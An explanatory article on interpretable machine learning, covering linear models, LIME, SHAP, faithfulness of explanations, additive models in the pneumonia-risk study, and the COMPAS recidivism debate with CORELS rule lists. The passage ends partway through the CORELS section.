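# Transparent models and post-hoc explanation: when weights or attention scores explain a model directly

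## Transparent models and explanations added afterwards

A machine-learning model is a formula whose numbers a computer has set by fitting it to past examples. To predict which applicants will fail to repay, a bank collects records of old loans, chooses a form for the formula and trains it, which means adjusting its numbers until the outputs come close to what happened. The formula's inputs are called features. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a model that predicts whether patients in critical care will die; its features include age and existing illnesses. A weight is a number, set by training, that the model multiplies by a feature or an intermediate result. A contribution is the amount that a feature adds to or subtracts from a particular output.

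A model with few weights counts as transparent because a person can read from them how an output came about. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) point out in *Why Should I Trust You?* that nobody can be expected to follow a prediction to which hundreds or thousands of features contribute, even if every weight is visible. The usual remedy is a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces for the finished model. Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, distinguish transparent designs from post-hoc explanations by the path of computation. In a transparent design, the output depends on the parts that a person reads, so changing one of them changes the output.

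### A linear model and its contributions

The standard example of a transparent model is the linear model, which multiplies each feature by its weight and adds up the results:

f(x) = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here the x's are the features, the w's are the weights (statisticians say coefficients) and b is a constant. Suppose a bank scores the risk of default as

score = 2 × late payments − 0.5 × years as a customer

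with b equal to zero. An applicant with three late payments and four years as a customer scores 6 − 2 = 4. The average applicant, with one late payment and six years, scores 2 − 3 = −1. The gap is 5 points, and the weights divide it without remainder. Two late payments more than average, at 2 points each, contribute +4. Two years fewer than average, at −0.5 each, contribute +1.

The sign of the second number depends on the baseline. This applicant's four years take 2 points off the score compared with a customer of zero years, but add a point compared with the average customer. Both statements are correct, so a reader needs to know the baseline to interpret a contribution.

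Real credit scoring is similar. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) reports that the American company FICO trains its credit models by logistic regression, partly for interpretability, and that their features include the number of late payments. Logistic regression computes a weighted sum like the one above, then converts it into a probability with an S-shaped curve. The features' contributions add up in the weighted sum but not in the probability.

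Many neural networks also contain multipliers that are computed from each input rather than fixed by training. An attention mechanism computes a score for each item in the input, such as each word of a sentence, and rescales the scores so that they are positive and sum to one. As *Is Attention Explanation?* (Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, 2022) describes, it then applies the scores to a set of values, one per item. The result is a weighted average. With values of 10, 20 and 60 and attention scores of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the average is 23.

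### How LIME and SHAP work

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), introduced by Ribeiro and colleagues, explains one output at a time, using only the model's inputs and outputs. It makes many altered copies of the input (for a text, by deleting words at random) and runs the model on each copy. It then fits a small linear model to the results, using only a few features and giving more weight to copies that are close to the original. The weights of this small model are the explanation. In an example from Ribeiro and colleagues, a model predicts that a patient has flu, and LIME lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) describes how the default software handles data in tables. It divides the range of each feature into bins, normally four, and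 creates artificial rows by picking a random bin for each feature and then a value inside it. The small model's inputs record only whether each value fell into the same bin as the original. The explanation therefore gives a weight to a range, such as "between two and five late payments", rather than to the number of late payments.

Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. SHAP is based on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain among players, which here are the features. The calculation starts from the model's mean output, the best guess about an applicant before any feature is known. It then reveals the features one at a time, measures how much each changes the expected output, and averages each feature's changes over every possible order. These averages always add up to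 the difference between the actual output and the mean output. Lundberg and Lee proved that this is the only way of dividing the output that has this property, gives zero to missing features, and never lowers a feature's share when its effect in the model grows.

The averaging matters when features interact. Suppose a model multiplies late payments by years as a customer, and the two features vary independently. The mean output is 1 × 6 = 6, and our applicant gets 3 × 4 = 12. If late payments come first, they raise the expected output from 6 to 18 (+12), and years then lower it to 12 (−6). If years come first, they lower it from 6 to 4 (−2), and late payments then raise it to 12 (+8). SHAP reports the averages, +10 for late payments and −4 for years, which few people would guess from the formula. With many features, the number of orders becomes enormous, so in practice the software approximates.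 One common version, KernelSHAP, fits a linear regression much as LIME does, but weights the altered copies differently.

### The same methods on a linear model

Many post-hoc methods for neural networks use the gradient, which is the slope of the output as one feature rises and the others stay fixed. For a linear model, that slope is the feature's weight, wⱼ. In the original credit score, the slopes are therefore 2 and −0.5 for every applicant.

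SHAP takes slightly longer to arrive at what the weights already gave. Reveal late payments first, and the expected score moves from −1 to 3; years then bring it to 4. Reveal years first, and the score moves from −1 to 0, then to 4. Either way late payments account for +4 and years for +1, so there is nothing to average. Lundberg and Lee give the general result: when the features are independent, the SHAP value of feature j is

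wⱼ × (xⱼ − mean of xⱼ)

(They print the starting point as b, but it has to be the mean output, −1 in our example, for the sum to be correct.) *Fair feature attribution for multi-output prediction* (2026) proves that the same holds for linear models with several outputs. If the features are independent, each feature's attribution depends on that feature alone.

The conclusion for LIME is similar, though the algebra is messier. Garreau and von Luxburg showed that, on a linear model, the number LIME gives a feature is proportional to the model's own weight, and that features the model ignores get zero, apart from sampling noise. The factor is the gap between a typical value in the applicant's bin and a typical value in the other bins, so it depends on how the software divided the data into bins. In an earlier analysis, *Explaining the Explainer* (2020), they also found that poorly chosen settings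 can make LIME miss important features.

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, put eight post-hoc methods into one framework, in which each method fits a linear model to the original over some neighbourhood of the input. They then tried the methods on a plain linear regression that predicts life expectancy from 20 features of a country, with data from the World Health Organization. On 100 test cases, the plain gradient and a smoothed version of it returned the weights. LIME and KernelSHAP, which in this set-up switch features off by setting them to zero, returned each weight times its input. For the credit applicant, the competing answers look like this:

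| Method | Late payments | Years as a customer | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 2 | −0.5 | wⱼ |
| LIME or KernelSHAP, features switched to zero | 6 | −2 | wⱼxⱼ |
| SHAP, compared with the average applicant | +4 | +1 | wⱼ(xⱼ − mean of xⱼ) |

Someone who saw only the methods' outputs might think they gave conflicting accounts of the model, but anyone with the two weights and the averages can calculate every row on a pocket calculator. Lundberg and Lee acknowledge the point at the start of their paper: "The best explanation of a simple model is the model itself."

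Linear models remain useful for testing post-hoc explanation methods because the correct explanation is known. Ribeiro and colleagues trained sparse logistic regressions and decision trees (models that reach an output through a chain of yes-or-no questions) on book and DVD reviews, and limited both to at most ten features for any one review. LIME recovered over 90% of the features the models used, which is a good result for a method that cannot inspect a model's internals, though reading the models directly would have recovered all of them. For a complex model, the correct explanation isn't known, and the methods can give different results that arithmetic cannot reconcile. Han and colleagues proved that when no linear model matches the original everywhere, an explanation that fits well in one neighbourhood must fit badly in some other.

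### Three senses of transparency

So far "transparent" has meant roughly "small enough to read". Lipton distinguishes three meanings. A model is simulatable if a person can take the inputs and the weights and work through every step to the output in reasonable time, as we just did with the credit score. It is decomposable if every part has a meaning that can be put into words. "Two points per late payment" qualifies, but a weight on an anonymous or heavily processed feature does not. The third meaning, algorithmic transparency, concerns the training procedure. For linear models, one can prove that training converges to a unique solution, even on a dataset nobody has seen yet, but Lipton notes that no comparable guarantee exists for deep neural networks.

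A model can be transparent in one of these senses and not in another, which is why they are separated. A linear model with ten thousand features has a well-understood training procedure, but no person could simulate it. A decision tree may be far too large to take in as a whole even though the path for any single case is short. Lipton also observes that linear models often need elaborate hand-made features to match the accuracy of neural networks, which can take in raw ones. A person can then follow the linear model's arithmetic without understanding its inputs. Lipton concludes that linear models are not strictly more interpretable than deep networks, and that anyone who makes a claim about interpretability should state which sense they mean. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still sorts its candidate models by these senses, and caps the depth of its standard decision trees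 so that a person can simulate them.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation can convince its reader and still be wrong about the model. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output, and plausible if people find it convincing. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation to be the model's reasoning. They argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because legal consequences follow from it.

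User studies may not reveal that an explanation is unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon trust the sensible-looking highlights and distrust the odd ones, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlights had nothing to do with the model's computation. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore argue that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement. They also expect that explanations of complex models can't be perfectly faithful, and prefer to measure how faithful a method is for particular tasks and inputs.

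The explanation of the credit score is faithful because adding 4 and 1 to the starting value of −1 gives the model's output. Jacovi and Goldberg warn against assuming the same of every model labelled "inherently interpretable". They treat the label as a claim to be checked by the same tests as any post-hoc method, and give the example of attention, where later work put the claim in doubt.

### Two questions about one weight

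A reader can correctly understand how a model computes a score and still mistake that for an explanation of the world. In a credit model, the weight in "2 × late payments" explains how the model computed the score, but not what makes people default. Rudin, whose *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) argues against post-hoc explanation when the stakes are high, also distinguishes how a model works from how the world works.

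Lipton gives the example of a linear model that predicts flu risk. The weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the other features include old age, infancy and weak immunity. This is plausibly because people at high risk get vaccinated more often, so without those features vaccination is a proxy for high risk. Each version of the model does use its weight to compute its output, but neither weight alone measures the vaccine's effect.

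The two questions also divide users of SHAP, who differ on whether to treat features as independent. In real data, long-standing customers may well have fewer late payments. Suppose each late payment above average goes with one year less as a customer, and each year below average goes with half a late payment more. Learning that our applicant has three late payments then also lowers the expected number of years from six to four. If SHAP takes such links into account, the shares change from +4 and +1 to +3.5 and +1.5, although the model has not changed. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. The version of SHAP that accounts for correlations gave credit even to body mass index, which was not in the model, while the version that ignores them gave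 it zero.

Chen and colleagues argue that both versions of SHAP have their uses, and they tested this on two tasks. For a model of loan defaults, they ranked each applicant's features by SHAP value and set them to their averages one by one. The predicted risk fell much faster with the ranking that cuts correlations, as expected, because that ranking picks features with nonzero weights in the model. The other task used gene measurements from leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. The ranking that follows correlations found more of the 40 genes, because the trained model tended to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest.

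That second result does not justify reading causes from correlation-aware scores in general. Haufe and colleagues argue that even a simple trained model cannot be interpreted unambiguously without knowing how its data were generated. A model may give a large weight to a suppressor variable, a feature unrelated to the outcome that helps cancel noise in another feature. In credit scoring, Lipton notes that applicants can improve their debt ratio by asking for higher credit limits while spending the same amount. An applicant who knew the model's weights could correctly predict how much this would improve their score, but the change would not make them better able to repay the loan.

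## Pneumonia risk: an additive model whose curves can be read

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a mid-1990s project, Cost-Effective HealthCare, that tried to predict which patients with pneumonia would die. Hospitals could then admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home, which is cheaper and, for people with weak immune systems, safer. Neural networks gave the most accurate predictions, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression. (The AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.) The researchers nevertheless judged the neural network too risky for real patients and chose logistic regression.

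Their reason came from another method in the study, which learned if-then rules, including one that said asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. But a hospital that used such a model to decide whom to admit would send asthmatics home without the care that had lowered their risk.

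The neural network had presumably learned the same pattern, and the researchers knew several ways to repair it, such as retraining the network without the asthma feature. They worried more about patterns nobody had noticed. For example, pregnant women might also have received more aggressive treatment, and the network might then recommend sending them home too. Logistic regression had also learned the asthma pattern, but as a single negative weight that a person could see and change.

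High accuracy on test patients does not protect against this problem, because those patients received the same care as the ones in the training data. In a later talk, Caruana (2017) argued that even an imaginary model with data on a million patients and an AUC of 0.95 would not be safe to use unless a human expert could understand and edit it first.

### From weights to curves

Two decades after the study, Caruana and colleagues went back to one of its datasets with a generalized additive model, or GAM. Like a linear model, a GAM adds up one contribution per feature, but it replaces each weight with a curve:

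g(E[y]) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

Here β₀ is a constant, and each f is a curve that turns the value of one feature into a contribution. E[y] is the expected outcome, here the probability of death p. The link function g converts it to a scale on which contributions add up. For a yes-or-no outcome, that scale is usually the log odds, log(p / (1 − p)). Logistic regression also adds contributions on this scale, then uses an S-shaped curve to convert the sum to a probability. If every f is a straight line, fⱼ(xⱼ) = wⱼxⱼ, the GAM is an ordinary logistic regression. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) therefore treats linear models as a special case of additive ones.

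In the pneumonia model, risk is low at body temperatures between 36 and 40 °C, somewhat higher below that range and much higher above 40.5 °C. A single weight couldn't represent this curve, because it can only make risk rise or fall steadily with temperature.

A plain GAM can't represent a case in which the effect of one feature depends on another. A version called GA²M therefore adds terms for selected pairs of features:

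g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

A person can read each pair term from a heat map with one feature on each axis. One map in the pneumonia model combines age and cancer. Among patients without cancer, risk rises with age, but among those with cancer, it is highest for the youngest, probably because cancers in young adults are often childhood cancers that doctors failed to cure.

The dataset covers 14,199 patients, of whom 10.86% died, and describes each by 46 features, from age and blood pressure to laboratory tests and chest X-ray findings. Caruana and colleagues trained their models on 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352. They also tried a much larger problem, predicting which patients would be back in hospital within 30 days of going home, with 3,956 features and almost 300,000 patients. The AUCs were:

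| Model | Pneumonia deaths | Readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Random forest (an average of many decision trees) | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| LogitBoost (trees added one after another, each correcting the last) | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |
| GAM | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| GA²M | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |

I don't think the order at the top of the pneumonia column means much, because the test set contains fewer than 500 deaths and the whole range of AUCs is under 0.015. The main result is that the readable models did no worse than the tree ensembles. The old neural network's AUC on this dataset was about 0.02 higher than logistic regression's, so it was roughly level with GA²M. Much of the gain over logistic regression seems to come from the shape of the curves. Medical experts had divided age and the other continuous features into ranges by hand for the logistic regression, and when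 Caruana and colleagues gave GA²M the same ranges, its AUC fell by about 0.01.

### How an explainable boosting machine learns its curves

The first GAMs, in the 1980s, used splines, which are smooth curves joined from short pieces. The tree-based method behind the pneumonia model now goes by the name explainable boosting machine (EBM). It works roughly as follows:

1. Start with flat curves, so that every patient has the same predicted risk, and compute the residuals, which are the gaps between predictions and outcomes.
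2. Take one feature, say age, and fit a small decision tree to the residuals using age alone. The tree cuts age into a few ranges and assigns a number to each. Add a small part of those numbers to the age curve.
3. Recompute the residuals and do the same with the next feature. After the last feature, return to the first, and keep cycling until predictions for patients outside the training data stop improving.
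4. Leave the finished curves alone and look for pairs of features that explain what remains in the residuals. Add the best pairs as two-way tables.
5. Shift each curve and table so that it averages zero over the training patients, and put the difference into the constant.

Caruana and colleagues trained the model on 100 random resamples of the patients and averaged the results. The error bars on each curve show the spread between resamples. The 46 features form 1,035 possible pairs. The final model has 56 terms, one for each feature and one for each of 10 selected pairs.

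The model may contain thousands of trees, but each uses only one feature or one pair of features. The trees that use only age therefore add up to a single table that lists a contribution for every age. In ordinary boosted trees, one tree can split on age, then blood pressure, then a laboratory result, so nobody can draw the sum as a set of curves.

A neural additive model has the same structure but uses a small neural network for each feature instead of the trees. Training adjusts all the networks together. Plotting the age network's output over a range of ages then gives the curve for age. Gao and colleagues list later versions, such as GAMI-Net and NODE-GA²M, that also have networks for pairs of features.

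### Reading and editing the model

A reader can calculate one patient's risk by looking up the patient's value on each curve, adding the contributions to the constant and converting the total to a probability. An average risk of about 10% corresponds to a constant of −2.2. In the pneumonia model, an age of 86 contributes +0.35 and a fever above 41.5 °C contributes about +1. If all the other terms are zero, an 86-year-old with such a fever scores −2.2 + 0.35 + 1 = −0.85, which is a 30% probability of death. For a 40-year-old with the same fever, age contributes −0.27, so the total is −1.47 and the probability is 19%.

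One point always multiplies the odds by about 2.7, but its effect on the probability depends on the patient's starting risk. It raises a 10% risk to 23% and a 50% risk to 73%.

Some features of the curves come from record-keeping. Caruana and colleagues found that the heart-rate curve is flat between 40 and 120 beats per minute because the data contain no values in that range. Hospitals had entered zero for every normal or unmeasured heart rate, which covered 91% of patients. The age curve has a small jump at 67, which may reflect retirement and a change of health insurance. Another jump at 86 is harder to explain and may be an accident of the data. The researchers point out that other accurate models probably contain similar jumps that nobody sees.

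The readmission model is harder to read because it has 4,456 terms. For one patient with a predicted risk of 93%, the six largest contributions included those for 40 inpatient stays in total, 19 in the past year, 10 in the past six months and 4 in the past three months. Those six add up to about 1.5 points, but the patient's total is nearly 5 points above that of a patient with average risk. Smaller terms left off the short list therefore account for more than two thirds of the difference. The full list is exact, but few doctors would read it. In Lipton's terms, the model is decomposable but not simulatable.

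The asthma term lowered predicted risk, as it had in the 1990s. An expert can simply delete the term or redraw it so that asthma raises the score. Because every term averages zero, deleting one does not shift the predictions up or down overall. Caruana and colleagues also found two effects that the original study had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain each lowered predicted risk, probably for the same reason as asthma.

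An expert who edits the curves still needs knowledge from outside the data. The curves don't show how dangerous asthma would be without intensive care, because almost all asthmatics in the data received it. Deleting the asthma column and retraining is not a safe substitute for editing. Caruana and colleagues warn that removing a feature changes the curves of correlated features, which could take over part of the asthma effect and make it harder to recognise.

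### Different curves with the same accuracy

The asthma curve accurately describes the model but misrepresents the danger of asthma. A separate problem is that an equally accurate additive model might have produced a different curve. Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020) compared several ways of training GAMs in *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* One of their datasets was COMPAS, which records the criminal histories of 6,172 defendants in Florida and whether they reoffended. Race had a strong effect on predicted risk in a spline model but almost no effect in a slightly more accurate variant of the EBM.

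The variant differed from a standard EBM only in the order of training. It always added the next tree to whichever feature reduced the error most, whereas a standard EBM cycles through the features. In the variant, strong features absorb effects that they share with weaker ones, leaving the weaker features with flat curves. The standard EBM did show an effect of race. Its average loss (a measure of error) was 0.586, against 0.589 for the variant, so there was little reason to prefer either for its accuracy. Someone checking the variant for racial bias could have seen the flat curve for race and wrongly concluded that there was none.

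Chang and colleagues also argue that models which concentrate on few features do worse for small groups. Their COMPAS evidence is weak because the 6% rise in loss for Asian defendants is based on only 31 people. An income dataset gives somewhat better support. The variant's loss on that dataset was 5% higher overall and 19% higher for the smallest racial group, which had 271 people.

The shape of a curve also depends on the method used to fit it. In data from intensive care, EBM found a sharp dip in risk where a measure of blood oxygen equals exactly 332. Hospitals rarely take this measurement in healthier patients, and someone had filled in the missing values with the average, which was 332. A spline can't bend sharply enough to show the dip, so it spread the effect over values from 300 to 600 and underestimated the risk of patients in that range. Chang and colleagues recommend tree-based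 GAMs partly for this reason, though smooth curves look more natural to most readers.

Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025) explain in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* why the data often don't determine which curves are correct. The simplest reason, which is harmless, is that adding 3 to every value of one curve and subtracting 3 from every value of another changes no predictions. Centring the curves at zero, as EBMs do, removes this ambiguity.

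Correlation between features is a worse problem, because centring does not fix it. Suppose two features are always equal and the outcome rises by 2 points for each unit increase in their shared value. A model could give each feature a slope of 1, or give them slopes of 2 and 0, or 5 and −3, and its predictions would be identical. Curves can have a similar problem, which statisticians call concurvity, even when the features are not linearly correlated. If some curve of one feature nearly matches a combination of curves of the others, a model can add that curve to the first feature's and subtract the combination from the others' with almost no change in its predictions.

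Zhang and colleagues tested a less extreme case with artificial data. They computed an outcome from three features, X₁, X₅ and X₆, plus noise, but X₅ was almost exactly the square of another feature, X₃. A neural additive model with the three correct features had a test error of 0.528, and one with X₃ in place of X₅ had 0.539, a difference within the variation between training runs. Anyone who saw only the second model would think X₃ directly affected the outcome. The set of models with nearly equal accuracy is called the Rashomon set, and Zhang and colleagues suggest showing experts several models from it rather than one.

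They also note that flexible neural networks make concurvity worse because they can approximate more shapes. One proposed remedy penalises a neural additive model when its curves are correlated, but when two features are identical, the penalty only makes the model rely on an arbitrary one of them. A steep curve also does not prove that its feature is related to the outcome, because an additive model can use a suppressor variable just as a linear model can.

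Pair terms can also make the curves for single features misleading. If cancer adds one point of risk and old age adds one point, with no interaction, one model can store this as two curves. Another can leave both curves flat and store everything in a table for the pair: 0 for a young patient without cancer, 1 for a patient with either, and 2 for a patient with both. Both models make the same predictions, but a reader of the second model's cancer curve would conclude that cancer doesn't matter.

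Zhang and colleagues use a formula in which the curves even point the wrong way:

f(x₁, x₂) = min(x₁, x₂) − 0.1x₁ − 0.1x₂

The two single-feature terms each slope downward. But raising x₁ by one unit raises the output by 0.9 as long as x₁ stays below x₂, because the pair term rises faster than the x₁ curve falls. The standard fix is to require each pair term to average zero along both of its features, which moves any effect that belongs to one feature into that feature's curve. EBMs reduce the problem by fitting the curves before they look for pairs. For a pneumonia patient with cancer, though, a reader still has to add the heat map for age and cancer to the age curve.

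### What readable curves cost in accuracy

In 2015, the pneumonia model cost nothing in accuracy. Whether that holds more generally depends on the data and, increasingly, on what one compares it with. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) set up *TabArena*, a benchmark that they update as new methods appear, with 51 datasets selected by hand from 1,053. Some of their AUCs show how uneven the cost is. CatBoost is a widely used program for boosted trees, and the figures are for tuned mixtures of several versions of each model:

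| Prediction task | Linear model | EBM | CatBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious payment trouble among borrowers | 0.841 | 0.865 | 0.867 |
| Hospital readmission of diabetics | 0.648 | 0.665 | 0.672 |
| Bank customers who leave | 0.773 | 0.864 | 0.870 |
| "Is this a good customer?" | 0.736 | 0.748 | 0.744 |
| Access requests by Amazon employees | 0.851 | 0.842 | 0.883 |

In four of the five rows, EBM is within 0.01 of CatBoost or ahead of it. For the bank customers, replacing weights with curves gained 0.091, and switching from curves to CatBoost gained another 0.006. The exception is the Amazon data, where EBM scored lower than even the linear model. The features in that dataset are mostly codes for managers, departments and job roles. A curve over arbitrary code numbers has no natural shape, which may partly explain the low score.

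Krishnamoorthy (2026) found similarly small gaps in *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data*. On 24 real datasets, the average AUC was 0.9080 for EBM, compared with 0.9094 for LightGBM and 0.9079 for XGBoost, both boosted-tree programs. Krishnamoorthy argues that EBMs can overlook pairs of features that are useless separately, but EBM did well in the paper's own test of this. With two such pairs hidden among 100 features, it scored 0.956, close to the 0.960 of Krishnamoorthy's method and far above XGBoost's 0.881. The more serious complaint is that EBMs are large. An average EBM on the real datasets had 2,278 table entries to inspect, while the most compact models had about 135 components and lost roughly 0.01 in AUC. Reading an EBM is less work than that count suggests, though, because neighbouring entries form a curve.

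But tabular foundation models such as TabPFN are now stronger competition than boosted trees. They are large neural networks trained in advance, often on millions of artificial tables. The user supplies a table of past cases with known outcomes, and the network predicts new cases without further training. In *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026), TabPFN-3 had a higher AUC than CatBoost on 13 of 14 loan-default datasets.

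*TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives the TabArena standings as of October 2026. The ratings are Elo scores, as in chess, so a 400-point lead means ten expected wins for every loss. The last column compares each method with the best method on each dataset and shows how much lower the best method's error was on average.

| Method | Elo | Gap to the best method |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 988 | 33.8% |
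| EBM | 1,254 | 20.6% |
| LightGBM | 1,411 | 17.1% |
| TabPFN-3.5 | 1,859 | 7.6% |
| Kumo-Tabular | 1,957 | 4.4% |

By these ratings, LightGBM should beat EBM on about seven in ten datasets, and TabPFN-3.5 should beat EBM on 97 in 100. Elo counts wins but ignores their size, so the last column better shows how much performance is lost by choosing EBM. Its gap is 3.5 percentage points wider than LightGBM's and 13 points wider than TabPFN-3.5's. The 13-point difference is about as large as EBM's gain over a linear model. These figures again describe mixtures of several EBMs. A tuned EBM without the mixing, which is closer to what a hospital would print and check, had a gap of 21.2%.

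An additive model with readable curves is therefore still only slightly less accurate than boosted trees, but it is now substantially less accurate than the best models available. Those models have nothing comparable to read. According to *A Comparative Framework for Evaluating Foundation Models on Tabular Data* (2026), four separate studies found that TabPFN v2 is not interpretable by itself and depends entirely on post-hoc tools. A hospital that chose such a model for its pneumonia patients would be in much the same position as the researchers of the 1990s. It could test for the asthma problem, which is already known, but it would have no curves to inspect for problems nobody has found yet.

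## Predicting re-arrest: a short rule list and the explanations of COMPAS

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a commercial system that American courts and jails use to estimate, among other things, how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. Northpointe, which now trades as equivant, developed it. Staff fill in a 137-item questionnaire, and the software turns some of the answers into risk scores from 1 to 10. Scores up to 4 count as low, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high.

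Unlike the pneumonia model, COMPAS has no published curves or weights. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider its scores at sentencing if they observe certain cautions, including a written notice that the company keeps the weighting of factors secret. equivant's *Risk/Needs Assessments* cites this ruling in the product's defence. Outsiders still cannot fully replicate the scores because the weights are proprietary, according to Severson (2026), *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center*, a draft study of a New Mexico jail that uses COMPAS to assign inmates to security levels. Anyone outside the company who wants to know why a defendant scored 8 has to infer it from the inputs and outputs.

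### ProPublica's model of the score

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica tried to do this for Broward County, Florida, where the sheriff's office used COMPAS mainly to decide whom to release before trial. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how reporters obtained the scores from 2013 and 2014 and matched them to court and jail records. The reporters counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending.

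They first compared scores with outcomes. Among defendants who did not reoffend, 45% of black defendants and 23% of white defendants had a medium or high score. Among those who did reoffend, 28% of black defendants and 48% of white defendants had a low score.

ProPublica then used logistic regression on race, age, sex, number of prior offences, type of charge and later reoffending to predict whether a defendant would get a medium or high score. Being black had a weight of 0.477 on the log-odds scale. For a white man aged 25 to 45 with a felony charge, no priors and no later offence, the regression gives an 18% chance of a medium or high score. For a black man with the same record, it gives 26%. ProPublica's statement that black defendants were 45% more likely to get a higher score comes from this comparison, and the figure applies only to that starting point. For a man under 25 with five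 priors, the same weight raises the chance from 76% to 83%, a relative increase of about a tenth.

ProPublica's regression is a post-hoc explanation of a model that the reporters could not inspect. Its weights show exactly how the regression works, but COMPAS may work differently. Suppose a secret score uses only age and gives one point for each year below 30. An outside analyst knows each defendant's race and whether they are under 25, but not their exact age. If the black defendants under 25 are 20 on average and the white defendants under 25 are 23, the black defendants score three points higher on average. The analyst's model can account for this gap only by giving a weight to race.

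### What COMPAS may depend on

In *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018) argued that ProPublica's analysis had a similar problem. The company's guide for practitioners defined the violence score as a weighted sum of age, age at first arrest and three subscales, each of which combines several questionnaire answers. Only the two ages could lower the score. A defendant with no criminal history, whose first arrest is the current one, should therefore have about the lowest score possible at that age. If the printed formula were right, these lowest scores would decrease linearly with age.

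Rudin and colleagues estimated that each year of age lowers the raw COMPAS score for general reoffending, which the software converts to a score from 1 to 10, by 0.056 points up to about age 33, 0.032 up to about 50, and 0.021 after that. They say that ProPublica's regression assumed a straight line for age, but the published table shows three age bands. Their objection still holds, because bands also miss the curve. The regression treats everyone between 25 and 45 as the same age, while the estimated curve falls by about 0.8 points over that range.

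Rudin and colleagues then subtracted the age curve from each score and tried to predict the remainder, with and without race as a feature. With boosted trees, the typical error was 0.520 without race and 0.506 with it. They concluded that COMPAS depends on race at most weakly after accounting for age and criminal history. The models with race did slightly better in all eight comparisons, so the results don't rule out a weak dependence. Criminal history also explained surprisingly little of the remainder. The rest may depend on the 22 questions about work, education and drug use, but nobody outside the company has the answers to them. A score could leave out race and still depend on questions whose answers differ by race.

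The reconstruction is a guess from outside, and Rudin and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot verify it. The company's replies suggest that they were right about age. *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2020) reports that company researchers called the printed formula an informal description and said the guide was not the place to discuss how the model transforms its variables. The researchers also described COMPAS as logistic regression on a small set of transformed features. If the company published such a model, it would be about as easy to read as a bank's credit score.

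*False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, a rejoinder to ProPublica, also concluded that the reporters had failed to show that COMPAS itself is biased. The gap in error rates comes from comparing scores with outcomes, so it does not depend on the disputed regression. But we can't tell from it which factors the score uses either. Rudin and colleagues found that a model based on age alone is as unfair as COMPAS by that measure.

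### A rule list from the same records

Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, asked whether a model that a judge could memorise would predict as well as COMPAS. They used a rule list, a series of if-then statements in which the first one that fits decides the prediction. Their algorithm, CORELS (Certifiably Optimal RulE ListS), found this one in the Florida data:

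1. If the defendant is 18 to 20 and male, predict a new arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the defendant is 21 to 23 and has two or three priors, predict a new arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three priors, predict a new arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no new arrest.

The explanation of a prediction is the rule that produced it, along with the fact that no earlier rule applied. For example, a 30-year-old with five priors gets a "yes" from the third rule but would get a "no" with three priors.

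A reader can also spot an oddity in the list, which an outsider could not do with COMPAS. The list predicts re-arrest for a 22-year-old woman with three priors but not for a 19-year-old woman with three priors, because the first rule covers only men and the second starts at age 21. It is hard to believe that the younger woman is less likely to be re-arrested. Perhaps the data included too few such women to justify another rule.

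### How CORELS proves that a list is the best

Most programs for building decision trees and rule lists are greedy. They choose the best first split or rule, then the best next one, and never reconsider. The result may be far from the best possible, and nobody can tell how far. CORELS gives every list a total to minimise:

total = share of training cases it gets wrong + λ × number of rules

The constant λ is the penalty for each rule in the list. Angelino and colleagues set it to 0.005, so an extra rule is worth including only if it corrects at least 0.5% of the training cases, or about 31 of 6,217 people.

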